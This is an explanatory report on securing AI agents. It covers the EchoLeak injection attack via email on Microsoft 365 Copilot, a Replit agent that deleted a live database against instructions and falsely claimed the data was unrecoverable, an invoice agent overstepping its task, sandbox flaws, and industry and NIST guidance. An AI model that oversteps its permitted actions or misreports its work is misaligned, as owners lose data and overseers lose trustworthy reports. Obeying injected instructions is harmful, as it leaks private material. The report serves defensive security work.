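### EchoLeak and untrusted email

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it send private material to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

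Copilot had permission to read everything involved, so access control worked as designed. But the system didn't keep text from strangers separate from private data, and nothing reliably limited where an answer could send information. Microsoft had filters against injected instructions, but the researchers got past them.

Aim Security published its findings on EchoLeak in June 2025, about five months after reporting the flaw to Microsoft, which had by then fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check this because the relevant logs belong to Microsoft and its customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack was possible, but not that anyone used it.

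### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from written requests. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The instruction to stop was only text in a prompt and did not change the agent's permissions. The agent could still write to the production database because Replit did not keep a separate one for development, so any mistake during development could destroy live data.

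The main public record is the conversation that Lemkin posted. In it, the agent admitted the deletion but falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He recovered it himself. Checking the database was the only way to tell which of the agent's statements was true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

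### Flaws in sandboxes

Several suppliers fixed flaws in isolation software in 2026 without any known attack on a customer. Early in the year, n8n, which makes software for automating business tasks, fixed two flaws that let logged-in users run code outside its sandbox. Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code that let code inside the sandbox affect what later ran outside it. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the Artifactory flaws and test the patches. A company that runs such products itself is protected only after it installs the new versions.

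### Why the cases do not give a rate

One documented case is enough to disprove the assumption that something can't happen. Before July 2026, for example, a designer might reasonably have assumed that agents in separate containers could not organise a joint attack. A good case report also shows the order of events, such as staff receiving an alert and then setting it aside, which a benchmark success rate does not show.

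Case reports are much weaker evidence of how often failures occur. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI found ten among 122, or about 8%, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. The difference reflects the tasks, the models and the open internet connection as much as any general tendency. Within AISI's test, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten harmful runs. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

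The known cases are also only those that someone found and disclosed. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face had made it public. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, several of these accounts might not exist. Laboratories also keep full transcripts of their tests, but many companies do not keep them for agents at work, so a similar failure in a company could go unnoticed.

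Organisations then decide what to publish. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A lawsuit could similarly influence whether companies disclose. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether training caused the behaviour. It expects these to take weeks or months.

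For a SOC, the most important omission from these cases is a triage model closing an alert about a real attack. Such errors were common in the tests on SOC data, but one becomes a case report only if somebody later discovers the attack and traces it back to an alert that a model closed.

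## What security teams do in practice

Some of the most practical advice on running agents comes from companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for heads of security, ends with seven first actions:

- Keep an inventory of trial and production agents, with each one's owner, purpose, systems, data and possible actions.
- Rank the agents by the harm they could do.
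- Set conditions that an agent must meet before it gets more access.
- Limit access to the task, and require an independent check before sensitive actions.
- Test the safeguards with planted instructions and improper tool calls.
- Review an agent again when its tools, data, autonomy or environment change.
- Make sure that staff can see who authorised an action and what changed, and can stop the agent.

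OpenAI suggests three measures for the ranking. An agent's *reachable surface* is everything it can access, change or contact. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with the controls working. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Suppose the triage agent may disconnect up to ten laptops an hour without approval. The hourly cap slows the agent but doesn't require a new decision, so if nobody is watching for eight hours overnight, the maximum completed effect is 80 disconnected laptops.

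An agent can also exceed its task without breaking any set limit. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to pay to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. The team therefore has to define the task by its purpose as well as by amounts and recipients.

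In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum describes how responsibility is divided among the companies involved. The Forum is an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The table draws on this description and adds the triage system's equivalents.

| Party | Role in the Forum's brief | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate likely uses, assess general risks, and keep working on defences against planted instructions and poisoned memory | The company that trained the two models |
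| Supplier of tools or of the software around the model | Provide parts that others build into their agents | The maker of the disconnection tool |
| Deployer | Sandbox the agent, limit its access, monitor it, validate inputs and outputs, and keep audit logs where appropriate | The company whose SOC runs the system |
| Outside service | Perhaps detect what an agent has authority to do | The threat-report service |
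| User | Choose suitable tasks, and grant and withdraw permissions | The analysts |

Like Wang and Zheng, the Forum warns against combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. It suggests limiting an email assistant to reading messages from trusted senders or to sending only to approved recipients. A SOC must read what strangers send, so it can't use the first option and has to restrict where data can go.

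### Where a supplier's interest may colour the advice

Both documents leave most of the concrete work to the customer. An auditor could check nearly everything on the Forum's list for deployers. The developers' list is mostly risk assessment and continuing research, and it doesn't include giving customers usable logs or warning them before a model changes. Tool suppliers have no stated duties, although the Forum warns that a compromised tool can run malicious code and plant instructions.

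OpenAI likewise says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This is partly fair, since only the customer knows which server runs the payroll. But a customer of a hosted agent cannot inspect how the provider separates its customers from one another. OpenAI accepts that responsibility for this often shifts towards the provider, and that a platform that stores credentials must protect them. As for evidence, it asks only that customers understand what the provider can supply. The Australian Signals Directorate's questions for vendors are more useful to a buyer because they call for a demonstration.

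OpenAI lists changes to tools, data, autonomy and environment that should trigger a new review, but does not mention a new model. The UK AI Security Institute was slow to revisit open internet access as models improved, which suggests that a new model should also trigger a review. But suppliers release new models often, and a full review of each one would slow their customers' upgrades.

OpenAI also describes agents as "well-equipped" to respond to incidents but cites no test. The errors made by METR's analysis agents are a reason for caution. However, OpenAI would restrict automated responses to narrow actions approved in advance and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people, which is sensible.

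Its advice to minimise or redact sensitive content in logs needs adjusting for a SOC. In triage, the text of an alert may be what misled the model, so a team that redacts it may be unable to explain a wrong verdict. For an office assistant, logging document identifiers may be enough, and storing less text protects employees' privacy.

Some of the advice deserves more trust because it runs against the supplier's interest. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and warns that the software around a model does not necessarily isolate anything. It also recommends limiting what agents can do until a team has evidence that the limits work, which may delay sales.

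### One agent from inventory to retirement

For a single agent, this advice becomes a sequence of steps. The table adds retirement, which is missing from OpenAI's seven actions.

| Step | What the team does for the triage agent | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | Records its purpose, systems, data, tools and possible actions | A named person accepts responsibility |
| Risk rating | Works out the maximum completed effect and how hard it is to undo | Someone other than the owner agrees with the rating |
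| Approval | Writes down likely failures, who can influence the agent, and which actions need a person | The head of the SOC signs for a stated scope |
| Limited trial | Lets the agent recommend disconnections while analysts decide | Error rates stay below limits set beforehand |
| Access review | Compares its permissions with its recorded actions | The owner justifies or removes each unused permission |
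| Incident drill | Stages a compromise of the agent | Staff stop the agent and end its access within a set time |
| Retirement | Disables its identity, tokens and connections | A request with its old credentials fails |

The inventory should also include the analytic part, which a strict list of agents would leave out. OpenAI recommends a second inventory for tools, with an owner and an expected effect for each one. If an update adds a new action to a tool that could previously only read data, the team should keep that action switched off until the owner has reviewed it. Reviewers should also test tools in combination, since a tool that reads confidential logs and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone but could leak the logs when used together.

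The trial can measure wrongful disconnections fairly quickly. If the agent recommends 40 disconnections a day and analysts check each one, the team has 300 cases after seven and a half days. If the cases are independent and none is a mistake, the true error rate is probably below about 1% (3 ÷ 300). The team learns little from the trial about wrongly closed alerts, because nobody knows which closed alerts came from real attacks. To measure these, the team can add recorded attacks to the queue without telling the people who run the system which alerts they are. If the system dismisses none of 60 such attacks, the true rate at which it dismisses attacks of that kind is probably below 5% (3 ÷ 60). Analysts should know that the queue contains tests, so that a test alarm does not set off a real response.

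Before the agent starts acting rather than only recommending, OpenAI wants the team to confirm that someone has approved the extra authority and that monitoring and recovery still work. The team could first let the agent act only on ordinary laptops in one office during working hours, when employees will report a mistake quickly, and decide about servers separately.

During an access review in a SOC, a permission that nobody has used for six months may be unnecessary, or it may exist for a rare emergency. Reviewers should therefore move emergency permissions to temporary elevation instead of deleting them or leaving them in place permanently.

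OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Suppose a responder ends the triage agent's process at 10:06. A token that the agent obtained earlier may work until 10:15 for anyone who has a copy. Revoking the token instead would not cancel a disconnection that the device service had already accepted. The drill should record four results:

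- how long it took someone to notice the problem
- when the agent stopped running
- when the last of its tokens stopped working
- whether staff found and reconnected every healthy machine

A team can also compare its incident response plan with ten voluntary practices from NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. According to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

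When a team retires an agent, it should keep the agent's logs and look for automation rules that depend on the agent's verdicts. For example, a rule that closes alerts marked harmless may fail or use old verdicts once the agent is gone. Someone also has to take over the agent's alerts, and the team may no longer have enough analysts to do so.

### What respondents told NIST

Two NIST consultations give some idea of what companies do and want. One, on agent identity, drew more than 600 responses. NIST (2026) asked open questions about how organisations use agents, what new problems they have, and which standards and technologies they rely on. It also asked in more detail about identification, authorisation, audit and prompt injection.

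NCCoE, which published the summary of these comments, now takes feedback on a rolling basis. *Back to the Future*, the August blog post by two NIST staff members, also draws on conversations with companies. It reports that companies and suppliers of identity products largely agree on treating each agent as an entity with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Many suppliers are already building registries and delegation features for this purpose.

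The post also describes practices that fall well short of this aim. Besides borrowed logins, NIST finds that companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that some give short-lived agents credentials that last much longer. Agents on employees' own computers are especially hard to manage centrally, but NIST expects them to persist because they are convenient and many developers prefer them. It also warns that an agent can request a password through MCP's procedure for asking a person for more information, though the protocol advises against this.

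Respondents disagreed about how well existing standards can handle AI agents. The Digital Chamber, a trade group, wants NIST to extend established standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE instead of replacing them. Khoury and Cerda, in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, also support applying existing standards. Aegis Labs argues that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, because their identity lasts but their purpose changes from task to task. In its view, basing an agent's permissions on roles and attributes makes them either dangerously broad or too narrow to be useful, so permissions should depend on a declared intent.

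The difficulty raised in the objection is real, but a new access control model does not remove it. Someone still has to establish the agent's intent, and a declaration written by the agent's language model could repeat a planted instruction. Taking a task limit from a ticket, as in the overlap rule, addresses much of the same problem with existing standards. In its post, NIST also favours building on what exists.

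These responses cannot show how common a view or practice is, because people chose whether to respond. Even if 400 of the 600 respondents had supported OAuth, this would not mean that two-thirds of companies use it or want to. A company with something to sell also has more reason to respond than a SOC that has solved the problem or never noticed it. Aegis Labs based its submission on its own specifications. *NIST NCCoE Public Comment* (Thornton, 2026) comes from the founder of a firm that builds identity and monitoring systems for agents. At least four of the public replies under NIST's blog post also came from people with their own products or proposals.

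The other consultation covered agent security more generally. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to provide guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

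Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026) names some of the companies behind these positions. Okta, which sells identity software, was among those that wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for virtual machines over containers. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, proposed a SOC that learns how each agent normally behaves, isolates suspicious ones and reverses their actions before the damage spreads. According to the paper, the combination recommended most often was least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. These suggestions can be right even when they match a company's products, but agreement among suppliers is weak evidence of what their customers have installed.

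### Why survey figures differ

Only a survey with a well-chosen sample could show how many companies keep an inventory of agents, share credentials, use sandboxes or can stop an agent. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) covers a report's warning that non-human identities, including agents, are outgrowing the systems that track them. The warning describes a trend, and any percentage would depend heavily on how the companies were surveyed.

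Survey results on how many of its agents a company inventories can depend heavily on how the survey defines an agent. For example, a security team might keep records of the three agents it approved, but not of the 40 coding assistants on developers' laptops or the 12 automated processes that call a language model. Its inventory would cover every agent if the survey counted only approved ones, but about 5% if it counted all 55 systems.

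Survey answers also depend on who replies. A head of security may know that policy requires every agent to have an owner, while an engineer knows of several that have none. A survey of people who attended a vendor's event will probably overrepresent companies already worried about agents. A vendor that sells inventories also has a reason to word its questions so that inventories look rare, so readers need the exact question and the sponsor's name as well as the result.

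Incidents are even harder to count consistently. OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. Suppose a SOC blocked 30 planted instructions, but a 31st led to a wrongful disconnection. The SOC may have had 31 incidents under OpenAI's definition, but it had one under a definition that requires actual harm. A company that keeps poor records may report none and so look safer than one that detects and records every attempt.

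Survey questions about logging and stopping agents have a similar weakness, because "yes" can mean very different things. A company may log an agent's final answers but not its tool calls, or be able to end an agent's process but not revoke its access tokens. A better survey would ask when the team last stopped an agent in a drill and how long its credentials continued to work. A team could also ask itself these questions each year, and would learn more from the answers than from comparing itself with an industry average.

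### Where practice falls furthest behind

The best-supported gap between advice and practice concerns agent identity. The joint guidance, OpenAI and most of the suppliers named above call for separate identities for agents, and the first two also call for short-lived credentials, but NIST describes borrowed passwords and long-lived keys as common. Large organisations have the problem too. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity. OpenAI removed a shared credential from its own test containers a month before advising companies in August to avoid shared credentials.

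Evidence also points to a gap in monitoring and incident response. The Technology Policy Institute found that Splunk, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all considered logging standards for agents underdeveloped. Splunk sells log analysis software, but the other two are a non-profit and a university research centre, so this view is not limited to vendors. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) brought together more than 400 people in May and covered gaps in preparation and response. NIST's list of further work includes updating its general incident response guide, improving evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A SOC that runs a hosted agent should therefore specify in its contract who will supply logs during an incident, and how quickly.

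There is less evidence on sandboxing. Respondents often recommended it, but that does not show how many companies use it or how well they configure it. A company may also have a product, such as Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default.

There is also little evidence on how quickly companies can stop an agent. This depends on staff decisions as well as technical means. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the suspicious run continue. A drill should therefore test whether the person on duty knows when to stop an agent and has the authority to do so without waiting for its owner.
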